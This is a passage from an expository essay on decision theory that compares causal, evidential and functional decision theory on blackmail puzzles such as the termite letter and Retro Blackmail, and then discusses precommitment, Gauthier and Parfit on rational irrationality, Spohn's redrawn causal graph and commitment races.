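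The fraction on the left is a refuser's risk of blackmail divided by a payer's. In Mechanical Blackmail, *d*/*D* is 1/1,000, so a refuser's risk must be less than a thousandth of a payer's.

If payers always get the letter, *u* + *v* is 1 and *u* is the blackmailer's error rate with refusers. The break-even error rate is then 0.1%.

| Error rate with refusers | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from paying | FDT agent |
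|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | $110 | $1,000 | refuses |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | refuses |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | indifferent |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | pays |
| 1% | $10,000 | $1,000 | pays |

Yudkowsky and Soares write that the FDT agent pays if the error rate is 0.011%. By their own figures, refusing would then cost only $110 on average, less than paying, so they must mean 0.11%.

The slip doesn't affect their argument, but the break-even point limits how well FDT protects against blackmail. The predictors in Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker are right 99% of the time, which is easily enough to make an FDT agent take one box and pay the driver. A blackmailer with the same accuracy would blackmail 1% of refusers and 99% of payers. Refusing would cost an average of $10,000 and paying an average of $990, so the FDT agent would wire the money, as CDT and EDT agents do. It refuses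 only when the threat depends very closely on its policy, or when the demand is a large fraction of the threatened damage.

Soares and Fallenstein's original version has a much larger demand. A researcher who has read the trading agent's source code releases a virus that will crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million, unless the agent sends $100 million within a day. If the damage is exactly $150 million, *d*/*D* is two thirds, and refusing is the better policy if it prevents more than a third of such attacks, so even a mediocre predictor is good enough for refusal to be better.

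A blackmailer who understands the condition can therefore choose a demand that an FDT agent will pay. If her error rate is 0.09%, the agent refuses to pay $1,000 but would pay $800, because refusing would cost it $900 on average. If her error rate is 1% and she always recognizes payers, she can ask for almost $10,000. Bad predictors can thus demand more than good ones, provided that their mistakes don't make blackmail unprofitable.

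Those mistakes also cost the blackmailer money. Suppose again that she is right 99% of the time about both refusers and payers, and let *s* be the share of her targets who pay. She earns an average of 0.99 × $1,000 per payer and loses an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 per refuser, so her average profit per target is 990*s* − 10,000(1 − *s*) dollars. This is positive only if *s* is above about 91%. If more than 9% of her targets were FDT agents and all of them refused, she would do better to stop blackmailing altogether, and *u* would fall to zero for everyone. An FDT agent that knows many others are running its procedure should include this effect when it estimates *u* and *v*, and may then refuse where an isolated agent would pay. The effect depends on the blackmailer stopping when she loses money.

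At the other extreme, *v* is zero when the blackmailer strikes with the same probability whatever the target's policy. The condition then fails whenever the damage exceeds the demand, so FDT agents pay blackmailers who have committed to strike regardless. Once CDT and EDT agents have the letter, they hold it fixed and treat every blackmailer this way, in effect setting *u* to 1 and *v* to 0.

### The termite letter

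The next puzzle, usually called XOR Blackmail, separates FDT from EDT more sharply. A homeowner hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts what the owner would do on receiving a certain letter. The predictor explains in the letter that she sent it only because exactly one of two things is true: either the house has no termites and the owner will pay the predictor $1,000, or the house has termites and the owner won't pay. The name comes from the logician's "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

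An EDT agent that receives the letter pays. Given the letter, paying means there are no termites, so the agent expects to lose $1,000. Refusing means there are termites, so it expects to lose $1,000,000.

Paying does nothing to the termites, however. Let *t* be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. An owner who would pay gets the letter only if the house is free of termites, which has probability 1 − *t*. An owner who would refuse gets it only if the house has them. Their average losses are

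$$\text{payer: } \$1{,}000{,}000\,t + \$1{,}000\,(1-t) \qquad\qquad \text{refuser: } \$1{,}000{,}000\,t$$

The termites cost both owners the same amount, and the payer loses a further $1,000 × (1 − *t*). If *t* is 1%, the payer loses $10,990 on average and the refuser loses $10,000.

Soares and Fallenstein's earlier version makes the waste more obvious. Their trading agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance that a scandal will bring down the head of a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million, so its expected loss is $600,000. A researcher sends it the same type of letter, asking for $100 million. An EDT agent pays, because conditional on paying there is no scandal, and $100 million is less than $150 million. Since the researcher sends the letter to a payer whenever there is no scandal, the policy costs the agent $99.6 million on average and does not change the risk of a scandal.

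This result doesn't require a perfect predictor either. Suppose she predicts correctly 99% of the time and *t* is 1%. Once the letter has arrived, the probability of termites is about 0.01% if the agent pays and 50% if it refuses. The EDT agent therefore expects to lose about $1,100 if it pays and $500,000 if it doesn't.

CDT and FDT agents both refuse, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. In the CDT agent's causal graph, the termites are upstream of its act, so paying costs $1,000 and doesn't change whatever probability it gives to termites after reading the letter. A CDT agent whose house has termites believes that if it had paid, the letter would still have come, the termites would still be there, and it would have lost another $1,000, even though an infallible predictor would then have sent a false letter.

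The FDT agent reasons that if it paid, the letter wouldn't have come, because the predictor would have foreseen the payment and, since the house does have termites, written nothing. The output of the agent's decision procedure affects when it receives letters and what it does with them, but has no effect on the termites. Paying would only mean that the agent gets the letter when the house has no termites, which gains it nothing, so it keeps its $1,000.

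*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents this as a choice between two pairs of possible worlds. The letter and the termites can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations, but an accurate predictor rules out two of them. If the agent would pay, the possible worlds are "letter, no termites" and "no letter, termites". If the agent would refuse, they are "letter, termites" and "no letter, no termites". Each pair contains one world with termites, and the agent's decision doesn't affect which world in the pair is actual. It determines only whether the letter arrives in the world with termites or the one without, so the agent gains little by paying $1,000.

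Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Termite dilemma* objects to calling the puzzle blackmail. The predictor didn't put the termites there and doesn't threaten to do anything. She finds the EDT agents in town whose houses are sound and writes to them, and they pay her. If she writes to a refuser, perhaps to keep up her reputation for honesty, the refuser gets a free and reliable warning about termites. An EDT agent's mistake, if it is one, is therefore not giving in to a threat but spending money on an act that would be good news but does no good, which the philosopher David Lewis called "an irrational policy of managing the news".

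### What an evidentialist can reply

Evidentialists can answer the smoking lesion problem with Ellery Eells's "tickle defense." If the lesion works by giving people an urge to smoke, an agent that notices the urge already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds none. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this doesn't help with the termite letter. The agent can know everything about its own urges and still not know whether there are termites, and because the letter is true, the agent's act remains decisive evidence. They also reject Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratification, which says an agent should choose an act only if it still looks best assuming the agent has settled on it. An agent that is already sure it will pay still regards refusing as evidence of termites, so paying passes the test.

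An evidentialist can instead defend paying by pointing out that, among people who have received the letter, those who paid lost $1,000 and have sound houses, while those who refused face $1,000,000 in damage. One-boxers use the same kind of argument when they ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. But payers come out ahead among recipients because the predictor writes to payers whose houses are sound and to refusers whose houses have termites. Across all the homeowners she considers, payers do worse by $1,000 × (1 − *t*). The defense works only if we ignore the people who got no letter, and the agent's policy helps determine who those people are.

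*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) offers a case where the trouble arises without an exotic predictor. John's captors have flipped a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes green for heads or red for tails, matching the coin 90% of the time. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure the light is red in any later round. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice on seeing red.

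John now sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, he is 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he pays, a red light might be one he rigged himself, so it is weaker evidence, and his confidence falls to between 50% and 90%. An EDT agent that fears torture enough therefore pays a dollar to make its own warning light less informative. CDT and FDT agents keep the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein think this supports Lewis's charge better than the termite letter does, but they acknowledge that the probabilities depend on a disputed view about how to reason when you don't know which round you are in, and that a ratification requirement would plausibly change the verdict. They also report a reply from the evidentialist Arif Ahmed, who would reserve the accusation of hiding from the news for a theory that recommended tampering with one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything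 seem fine. EDT doesn't recommend that. Even if this reply clears EDT of the accusation, John still loses a dollar and gains nothing by paying it.

An EDT agent would choose to refuse if it could decide before any letter arrived. At that point, learning that it is a refuser would tell it nothing about termites, so it would pay up to $1,000 × (1 − *t*) for a way to commit itself to refusing. It might also arrange to have the predictor's letters thrown away unread. An EDT agent that gets the letter without warning has no chance to do either, and pays.

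The 2024 post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that this pattern is consistent. Its example concerns bets that lose money in combination. An EDT agent should commit beforehand to refusing the combination if it can. If it never had that chance, it should act on what it now believes, because the alternatives it once considered possible don't exist. Applied to the termite letter, this means committing to refuse when possible and otherwise paying. The position is coherent, but it lets the predictor collect money from every EDT agent that did not anticipate her.

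An updateless EDT agent also refuses to pay her, because before the letter arrives the probability of termites is *t* under either policy, and paying costs an extra $1,000 × (1 − *t*). In Mechanical Blackmail the agent compares *uD* with (*u* + *v*)*d* and gets the same answer as the FDT agent. This suggests that the termite letter is an objection to evidential reasoning combined with updating on the letter, but not to evidential reasoning about policies. An evidentialist who accepts this remedy must also accept refusing a mechanical blackmailer after the program has started, which many people find harder to accept than paying in response to the termite letter.

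An agent that still updates may be able to reach a similar result. A predictor might work by simulating the agent reading the letter, and it would predict badly if the simulation could tell that it was one. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, observes that anyone reading the letter should then wonder whether they are the simulation, which makes their reasoning more updateless. The post *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* finds that this kind of uncertainty seems to be enough for EDT to succeed in that puzzle.

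Whether the agent pays after reading the termite letter depends on how it treats its own existence as evidence. Suppose the predictor always runs one simulation, *t* is 1%, and the simulated agent cares about the real owner's money. Under one rule, the agent eliminates only worlds in which nobody makes its observation. In every world, at least the simulated agent reads the letter, so reading it is no evidence of termites. The probability of termites stays at 1% whatever the agent does, so it refuses to pay.

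A rival rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, weights each world in proportion to how many times somebody in it makes the observation. If the agent is a payer, the observation occurs twice in a sound house, once in a simulation and once in reality, but only in the simulation if the house has termites. The probability of termites is then about 0.5%. If the agent is a refuser, the counts are reversed and the probability is about 2%. The agent expects to lose roughly $6,000 if it pays and $19,800 if it refuses, so it still pays. The possibility of being a simulation therefore keeps the EDT agent from paying only if the agent also uses the right updating rule.

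### Who pays

The updateless entries below are based on the policy comparison in both cases. Those for updateless CDT also depend on the assumption, as in Newcomb's problem, that the agent's policy counts as a cause of the prediction.

| Theory | Mechanical Blackmail | Termite letter |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pays, because the program is already running and $1,000 is less than $1,000,000 | Refuses, because paying can't remove termites |
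| EDT | Pays, because with the letter in hand refusing would be news of a $1,000,000 loss | Pays, because with the letter in hand paying would be news of a sound house |
| FDT | Refuses if that prevents more than 99.9% of the blackmail a payer would face, and otherwise pays | Refuses, because its answer affects when the letter comes and has no effect on the termites |
| Updateless CDT | Same as FDT, because it chooses a policy before the blackmailer predicts it | Refuses, because a policy of paying costs money and removes no termites |
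| Updateless EDT | Same as FDT, because being a refuser is evidence of receiving less blackmail | Refuses, because being a refuser is no evidence of termites before the letter comes |

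## Binding oneself in advance, and where causal decision theory cannot

A causal decision theorist can grant that CDT agents pay blackmailers and still see no need for a new theory. An agent that expects blackmail can bind itself in advance to refuse, and CDT recommends this whenever the agent would lose less by binding itself than by being blackmailed. This works if the agent can bind itself before the blackmailer predicts what it will do, but not if she bases her prediction on something that predates the commitment, such as a copy of the agent's original source code. A CDT agent then sees nothing to gain from committing and declines even when it would lose nothing by doing so.

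### Gaining by giving up options

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away. If the seller knows about the bet and would rather have $16,000 than keep the house, she has to sell at that price.

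The bet works like the Responder's promise of $10,000 to a friend. Once the bet is in place, refusing $17,000 is the buyer's best choice, so his refusal satisfies subgame perfection, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965.

Selten wasn't comfortable with everything his test implied. In an example he published in 1978, a chain store faces a possible competitor in each of twenty towns. Fighting a competitor is costly, and in the last town it can't scare off anyone else, so the store won't fight there. A fight in the nineteenth town therefore can't affect what happens in the twentieth, so the store won't fight there either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. Selten accepted the logic but said that in the store's place he would try to deter the early entrants anyway.

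In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) describes a more drastic case, which he takes from Schelling and calls Schelling's Case. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. The man would be irrational to ignore the threat, but even if he obeys, the robber may kill them all to reduce the chance of being caught. So the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats no longer affect the man and that the man is in no state to call the police, so the robber has less reason to kill anyone.

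A CDT agent can make the bet or take the drug, since both have useful effects. Philosophers writing about nuclear weapons asked what happens when no such way of binding oneself is available. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a nation that is confident of deterring a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate, provided it really intends to. Retaliating would achieve nothing if deterrence failed, so the nation seems to have an excellent reason to form the intention but no reason to act on it.

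Philosophers disagree about whether these two verdicts are compatible. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) groups Kavka with David Lewis, because both think the threat and its execution need separate justifications. Dworkin sides with David Gauthier, who held that if making the threat is rational, carrying it out needs no further justification.

### Gauthier's case for keeping to the plan

Gauthier defended retaliation on these grounds in 1984. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour objected that his reasoning makes sense only if a precommitment guarantees that the retaliator will carry out the threat. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier argued more fully that a rational agent can bind itself without a device, but he gave up part of his defence of threats.

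Gauthier starts with two farmers, one whose crops will be ready next week and a neighbour whose crops will be ready a week later. Both would gain by harvesting together, but the first farmer is about to retire to Florida and will have nothing to gain from returning the help. If he always does what is best for him from that moment on, he can't sincerely promise to help, and his neighbour, who knows this, leaves him to harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects on how well the agent's life goes, including the deals it makes possible as well as the acts it selects. By that standard, the farmer should deliberate in a way that leads him to keep the promise, and keeping it is rational.

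Gauthier applies the same argument to a puzzle that Kavka published in 1983. A rich scholar will pay you a million dollars at midnight if you then sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. Kavka thought that drinking it could not be rational, because by morning it would only make you ill. Gauthier asks whether you would let someone strap you to a couch overnight, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight. If the scholar accepted this as proof of your intention, the money would be worth both the bad night and the illness. But then making up your mind to drink the toxin is better, since you get the same money without the bad night.

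A CDT agent would agree to the couch. It couldn't commit without such a device, because it knows that an unbound CDT agent will leave the glass alone in the morning. The logical precommitment that FDT's defenders have in mind requires no device.

Gauthier had more difficulty with threats. Suppose two farmers share a lane to the road and one stops helping to maintain it. The other could threaten to let it decay, although he would rather repair it alone than lose it. Gauthier's test is whether keeping a commitment leaves the agent at least as well off as having made none. The farmer who keeps his promise after the harvest passes because he ends up better off than if he had never promised, but a farmer who carries out a failed threat ends up worse off than if he had never made it. In 1984 Gauthier had asked only whether making the threat was reasonable at the time. He now objected that the threat's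 failure is new information, which an agent who retaliates anyway disregards.

This test also rules out some useful promises. In one of Gauthier's examples, a farmer who harvests alone has a life at level 5. If he exchanges help with his neighbour, his life will be at level 8 with probability 0.8 and at 0 otherwise, an average of 6.4. He would like to promise to return the help whatever happens. But if the bad outcome occurs, under the test he need not keep the promise, so he can sincerely promise only to help if things go well. His neighbour would average 8 from that but gets 9 by working alone, so she declines.

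To recover such promises, he allows agents to commit to policies. A firm that has a policy of retaliating against price cuts may lose money on one retaliation but still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. The firm then has reason to retaliate, and Selten's chain store could fight its early competitors for the same reason. It remains irrational to carry out an "apocalyptic" threat, one whose execution would harm the agent more than the policy could ever have helped. A rational agent therefore cannot sincerely make such a threat, even when doing so would probably save it from disaster.

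Under this revised test, a Responder who plays many games may rationally refuse a particular $1, because a $9 threshold pays on average if more than one Proposer in nine foresees it. In Mechanical Blackmail, each deterred blackmailer saves the agent $1,000, while refusing after the letter arrives costs $999,000 more than paying. The policy would have to deter 999 blackmailers to make up for one refusal. By Gauthier's test, an agent that knows it won't deter that many should pay. An FDT agent may still refuse, because it compares the policies' average outcomes as calculated before the letter arrives. Gauthier's theory therefore supports ordinary hard bargaining much better than it supports ruinous resistance to blackmail.

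### Rational irrationality

Parfit rejected the whole approach, arguing that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition and still irrational to act on it.

In one of Parfit's examples, two castaways can read each other's dispositions. One regularly threatens to explode a bomb, hoping to enslave the other. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber demands a coconut and says he will otherwise blow them both up. Gauthier's original view implied that the victim should keep the coconut and die, and Gauthier once accepted this. On his revised view, the victim may give in, because the disposition to ignore threats has turned out badly for him. Parfit then supposes that the victim would have died some time ago without this disposition. It has now done him more good than harm, so on the revised view he should keep the coconut and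 die. Parfit adds that rescuers have just landed and will free the victim, to show that death would be a real loss.

The case of the drugged father is a more vivid example of the same point. While the drug lasts, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier answered that these acts are useful because they convince the robber. But suppose the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does. The acts then do only harm, although they come from a disposition that it was rational to acquire. Parfit finds it hard to believe they are rational.

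Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, took the same side. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), he says that forming the intention to retaliate and retaliating are two acts, and that we can consistently approve of one and condemn the other. He finds it sad that the right act might cause the wrong one. He considers the objection that an intention includes a desire, so an agent who implanted the intention would have a reason to act on it. He answers that acting on it would satisfy the implanted desire but might still frustrate the agent's desires taken as a whole.

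If Parfit and Lewis are right, CDT agents can have all the commitments they need without abandoning CDT. Parfit points out that, under the standard theory of self-interest, we should already acquire whatever dispositions will benefit us. The theory differs from Gauthier's view only about the acts that follow. In practice, an agent may find it hard to make itself disposed to do what it considers irrational, and might need drugs or hypnosis. It would also have to acquire the disposition early enough, and for a CDT agent the deadline can be stricter than it looks.

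### Buying the device and paying to remove it

A CDT agent that expects Mechanical Blackmail from a perfect predictor will pay up to $1,000 for a device that makes it refuse, if it can buy the device before the blackmailer predicts its behaviour. The purchase then causes her not to blackmail it, which saves it $1,000. If she would instead wrongly blackmail 0.09% of refusers, the device reduces the agent's average loss from $1,000 to $900, so it will pay up to $100.

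Suppose the device is in place and the letter arrives anyway. The agent stands to lose $1,000,000 because it can't pay the $1,000, so it would pay up to $999,000 to have the device removed. If anyone could remove it for less, the blackmailer would foresee that, and the device would not protect the agent.

Whether a CDT agent has a use for the device depends on when the blackmailer makes her prediction. Once she has made it, the agent has no use for the device, even before the letter arrives, because the device could no longer prevent the blackmail and would only stop the agent from paying.

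Soares and Fallenstein show the same reversal with an agent about to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The payoffs are the same as in the repeated game against an LDT agent. Before the copying, a CDT agent will modify itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get $2 instead of $1. If it misses that chance, it will refuse the same modification afterwards, because changing itself no longer causes any change in the copy. If a CDT agent made the change in time but regained its old way of deliberating after the copying, it would want to undo the change, and would pay up to $1 to be able to defect and get $3 instead of $2.

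A CDT agent accepts only some offers to bind itself in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two such offers, one to bind the agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem and another to bind it not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. If the first offer comes before the prediction, the agent accepts, because being bound will cause the predictor to fill the box. It declines the second, however early it comes, because not smoking doesn't prevent the cancer. A CDT agent can thus tell useful commitments from useless ones, as long as the useful ones work by causing the benefit.

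### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein designed Retro Blackmail to break this connection. It uses the same trading agent and virus as their earlier blackmail case, but changes what the researcher knows and when she learns it:

1. The researcher obtains the agent's original source code.
2. The agent, which knows the whole situation, gets an opportunity to modify itself so that it will refuse all such demands.
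3. The researcher works out from the original code whether the agent would use that opportunity, and whether it would then pay.
4. If she is confident that it would pay, she releases the virus and demands $100 million. If she doesn't get the money, the virus costs each of them $150 million.

The researcher gains $100 million if her target pays and loses $150 million if the target refuses, so even if she were indifferent to risk, she would need the chance of payment to be above 60%. She is also risk-averse, so she will not threaten someone who is likely to refuse.

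When the agent considers modifying itself, it can think of the researcher as running a second instance of the agent from the original code. That instance faces the same choice in her prediction, and the agent's losses depend on both choices.

| | Predicted instance commits | Predicted instance doesn't commit |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent commits** | $0 | $150 million |
| **Agent doesn't commit** | $0 | $100 million |

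A CDT agent compares the two rows within each column, because modifying itself has no causal effect on an instance that the researcher derives from its old code. If the predicted instance commits, the researcher doesn't release the virus, and the agent's choice makes no difference. If the predicted instance doesn't commit, the researcher releases the virus, and an agent that has committed loses another $50 million because it can't pay. Committing is never better and sometimes worse, so the agent declines. The researcher predicts this, releases the virus and collects her $100 million.

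The agent would even pay to avoid the commitment. If it thinks the predicted instance will decline with probability *q*, it expects the modification to cost it 50*q* million dollars. If *q* is 1, it would pay $49 million to stop somebody from installing the modification, according to Soares and Fallenstein. It would do this even though agents that accept the modification lose nothing.

An FDT agent considers only the top-left and bottom-right cells, because it and the predicted instance start from the same code, face the same question and so reach the same conclusion. It loses nothing if it commits and $100 million if it doesn't, so it commits. An ordinary EDT agent should also commit if it gets the offer before it learns about any virus, since its commitment would be strong evidence that the predicted instance commits too.

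Giving the CDT agent more time doesn't help. Even if it considers the problem long before the researcher steals anything, she will still predict from the code it started with, and nothing it does after it starts running can change what that code was. Soares and Fallenstein therefore conclude that it would never adopt the modification, even though the modification is free. It would, however, pay to destroy every copy of the original code or to guard the copies better, because those acts can causally prevent the blackmail.

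In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992), Gibbard, who developed an early version of CDT with William Harper, gave a principled reason for holding other people's predictions fixed. When both players know what is rational, it may be reasonable to think "If I am going to do this, my opponent expects it." But it doesn't follow that "If I were to do this, my opponent would have expected it," because if the act is not the rational one, the opponent expected something else.

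Gibbard gives the example of a multiple-choice test. You have won prizes of $58 and $67, and you can collect them only if you mark the correct total. You are good at arithmetic, so you can say that if you are going to mark $130, the total is $130. But it would be wishful thinking to mark $130 because you would rather have $130 than $125. Likewise, he thinks, you shouldn't choose a strategy because you would like your opponent to have foreseen it. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If both reasoned that way, they would crash.

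The analogy with arithmetic is weaker in Retro Blackmail. The sum of 58 and 67 has nothing to do with how you answer the test, whereas the researcher made her prediction by working out how code like the agent's would answer. Because she doesn't just assume that the agent will do whatever is rational, she would find out if its code led it to make an irrational commitment. A causal decision theorist can still truthfully say that the agent's present act doesn't affect her, but the case is still not like marking a wrong total on a test.

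### The agent that CDT would build

Soares and Fallenstein show that a CDT agent that can rewrite itself will never turn itself into something like an FDT agent. At a given time *t*, it wants to become an agent that always does whatever it would have been best to bind itself to, judged by the causal effects of choosing at *t*. This successor will keep commitments that a plain CDT agent would drop. But it also cares about an apparently arbitrary date, because the rewriting at *t* can causally affect a copy or a predictor's information only if it comes from the agent after *t*.

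| Problem | Prediction or copy comes from the agent after *t* | Prediction or copy comes from the agent before *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | takes one box | takes both boxes |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | cooperates | defects |
| Blackmail by an accurate predictor | refuses | pays |

The successor does better than CDT, and it may do as well as FDT in a world where nobody has old information about it. But anyone who holds the original code can exploit the successor for as long as it exists. Soares and Fallenstein see this as a reason for programmers to get an artificial agent's decision theory right at the start instead of leaving the agent to correct it.

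Updatelessness is not enough in Retro Blackmail either. An updateless CDT agent refuses to pay in Mechanical Blackmail because it treats its policy as a cause of the prediction. In Retro Blackmail, the agent's original code causes the prediction and the agent chooses its policy later. The policy therefore doesn't cause the prediction, and Soares and Fallenstein expect the agent to pay. To refuse, an agent must take into account the logical dependence between its policy and the prediction, as it must with a twin's choice in order to cooperate.

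### Is it rational to be inconsistent over time?

Some causal decision theorists accept that a rational agent will want to bind itself now and will later want to break free. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this view to Simon Burgess, in a 2004 paper, and to James Joyce, in a conversation in 2015. The view fits Mechanical Blackmail well, because a commitment to refuse would cause good results if made before the prediction but bad ones if made after the letter arrives. The agent's circumstances have changed, so it is not very surprising that its preference about the device has changed too.

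Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the correct theory should endorse its own use, and that a theory which recommends abandoning it as soon as possible is a poor candidate. An objection that Parfit reports suggests an answer. Shelly Kagan raised it against Gauthier's early argument, which tried to support a new theory of rationality by showing that the old one recommends believing it. If the old theory is true, its rival is false, however useful it may be to believe, and if the old theory is false, its recommendation carries no weight. Similarly, CDT could be the true theory of which acts are rational and still recommend that agents stop following it. It recommends the dated successor, not FDT, so it is unfair to accuse its defenders of recommending FDT by their own standards.

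Retro Blackmail raises a different problem for Burgess and Joyce, because the CDT agent is consistent over time. It declines to commit to refusing payment both before and after the researcher has the code, and it pays once the virus is out. The conflict is between the agent and its programmer. A programmer who follows CDT would write an agent that refuses, because the code she writes causes the researcher's prediction, but the finished agent would reject the same change if she offered it a minute later. Allowing rational agents to change their minds doesn't explain why the agent should be content to lose $100 million. To explain that, a causal decision theorist has to say that the agent's reasoning isn't at fault for the loss.

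### Spohn's redrawn graph

Wolfgang Spohn, who had defended taking both boxes since 1976, came to think that this kind of excuse "sounds self-pitying". In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he tries to show that a causal decision theorist should take one box, without giving up the rule that only causes matter.

Spohn starts by separating an act from the decision that produces it. The usual causal graph of Newcomb's problem contains the act of taking one or two boxes, with no arrow from that act to the prediction. Spohn adds the agent's decision as a separate variable. If the agent decides early enough, the decision can cause both the later act and the prediction, so deciding to take only the opaque box causes the predictor to fill it. All the arrows run forward in time. If we leave the decision out of the graph again, an arrow seems to run backwards from the act to the prediction,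 but only because the decision causes both.

Spohn thinks the toxin puzzle shows this most clearly. In his version, a brain scanner reads your intention before midnight. If you decide in the evening, the decision causes both the scanner's reading and your drinking the next day. You therefore decide to drink, collect the reward and drink without thinking further. This works only if you have really decided, which for him means that you refuse to reconsider. You haven't really decided if you still expect to choose again when you see the glass.

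Spohn's graph doesn't commit him to EDT's advice about smoking. In the smoking lesion problem, he agrees with CDT that the agent may as well smoke. But if the desire to smoke caused cancer by some route other than smoking, he thinks a rational person should not have that desire. He treats only the second case like Newcomb's problem, because only there does the agent's own state of mind cause the bad result. His argument depends on decisions having effects other than the acts they lead to. This part is plausible, because people's faces and gestures often reveal what they intend, as they do to the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker.

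Timing is harder to account for, because the agent in Newcomb's problem may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has left. Spohn suggests that the agent was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as you may already believe that polar bears don't live in Africa without ever having thought about it. He concedes that this may be the weak point of his account.

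In Retro Blackmail, the outcome depends on when the agent commits to refusing. If the agent decides when it gets the chance to modify itself, the researcher already has its original code. The decision comes too late to cause her prediction, and the original code is a common cause of both. The philosopher Ellery Eells had drawn Newcomb's problem the same way, with an earlier factor causing both the decision and the prediction, and Spohn agrees that on Eells's graph the agent should take both boxes. By the same reasoning, the agent in Retro Blackmail should decline the commitment and pay. If instead the agent was committed to refusing from the moment it started running, the commitment is in the original code, so the researcher finds it there and leaves the agent alone.

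Spohn's proposal therefore protects an agent programmed to refuse, but it gives other agents no way to become refusers. He could answer that a fully rational agent was always committed to refusing because it is rational. But an artificial agent's programmers made that early "decision", and it is odd to credit the agent with a choice made before it existed. FDT doesn't need to specify when the decision was made, because it treats the decision as the output of the agent's procedure, wherever and whenever that output is computed.

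The two approaches also recommend different actions when the agents' decisions have no common cause. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently arrive at the same decision theory. If a member of each met in a prisoner's dilemma, FDT agents who knew that they reasoned alike would cooperate. Spohn's agents would defect, because neither agent's decision, however early, could have caused the other's.

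## When both sides can commit

The $9 threshold works against a CDT Proposer because he adapts to it. An opponent who also commits logically may refuse to adapt, and then two policies that would each have beaten a CDT agent can ruin both players. Logical decision theory has no agreed way to prevent this. Some of its defenders expect sufficiently capable agents to find one, but critics reply that each side has the same reason to keep its commitment.

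### Two drivers who won't swerve

The problem is easiest to see in Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the row driver's payoff listed first.

| | Swerve | Go straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| **Go straight** | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

A CDT driver who can predict the other driver does the opposite of what she will do. If she is updateless and knows this about him, she adopts the policy of going straight no matter what. He foresees this and swerves, so she gets 5 and he gets −1.

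Now suppose both drivers are updateless. Each wants a fixed policy while the other adapts. If only one is unresponsive, that driver wins. If both are, they crash and lose 100 each, although each may have chosen the policy that looked best beforehand.

We can work out how optimistic a driver has to be to take that risk. Let *c* be the chance that the other driver has already committed to going straight. Otherwise, suppose he would give way to a committed driver, and would agree with an uncommitted one to toss a coin for who swerves, which is worth 2 to each on average. Committing is better than staying flexible when

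$$5(1-c) - 100c \;>\; 2(1-c) - c, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad c < \frac{3}{102} \approx 2.9\%.$$

If everyone had accurate beliefs, crashes would be rare. Committing and staying flexible would have the same expected payoff once one driver in 34 had committed, and about one meeting in 1,156 would then end in a crash. The main danger is that drivers misjudge each other. If two drivers each think there is only a 1% chance that the other has committed, both will commit and crash. Drivers who mind crashing less also take bigger risks. If each lost only 5 in a crash, a driver would commit whenever *c* was below 43%.

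The same thing happens in the Ultimatum Game when the Proposer has a limit of his own. If he never offers more than $1 and the Responder refuses anything below $9, they lose the whole $10. This can happen even when neither side is greedy. In the used-car example, a seller who insists on 60% of the gain won't sell below $6,800, and a buyer who insists on an even split won't pay more than $6,500. The $300 gap between their limits prevents a sale that would have gained them $3,000 in total.

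Matching limits are stable, but every split is a Nash equilibrium outcome, so stability doesn't determine which limits the players should choose. Backward induction doesn't determine this either when both players keep to policies.

### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo describes the resulting race to commit first in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Reputation usually restrains them, since a child who hands over his lunch money can expect to lose it again tomorrow. But when the stakes are high enough, reputation may not matter much, and each agent wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to.

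Each agent in such a race thinks, learns about others and makes commitments on its own timeline. Which agent counts as first depends on how much each has learned about the other's commitment when it makes its own, not on clock time. Suppose a buyer settles on her policy on Monday, after working out how much the seller is going to insist on. The seller settles on his policy on Tuesday without having thought about her at all. He still counts as first, because her policy depends on his and not the other way round.

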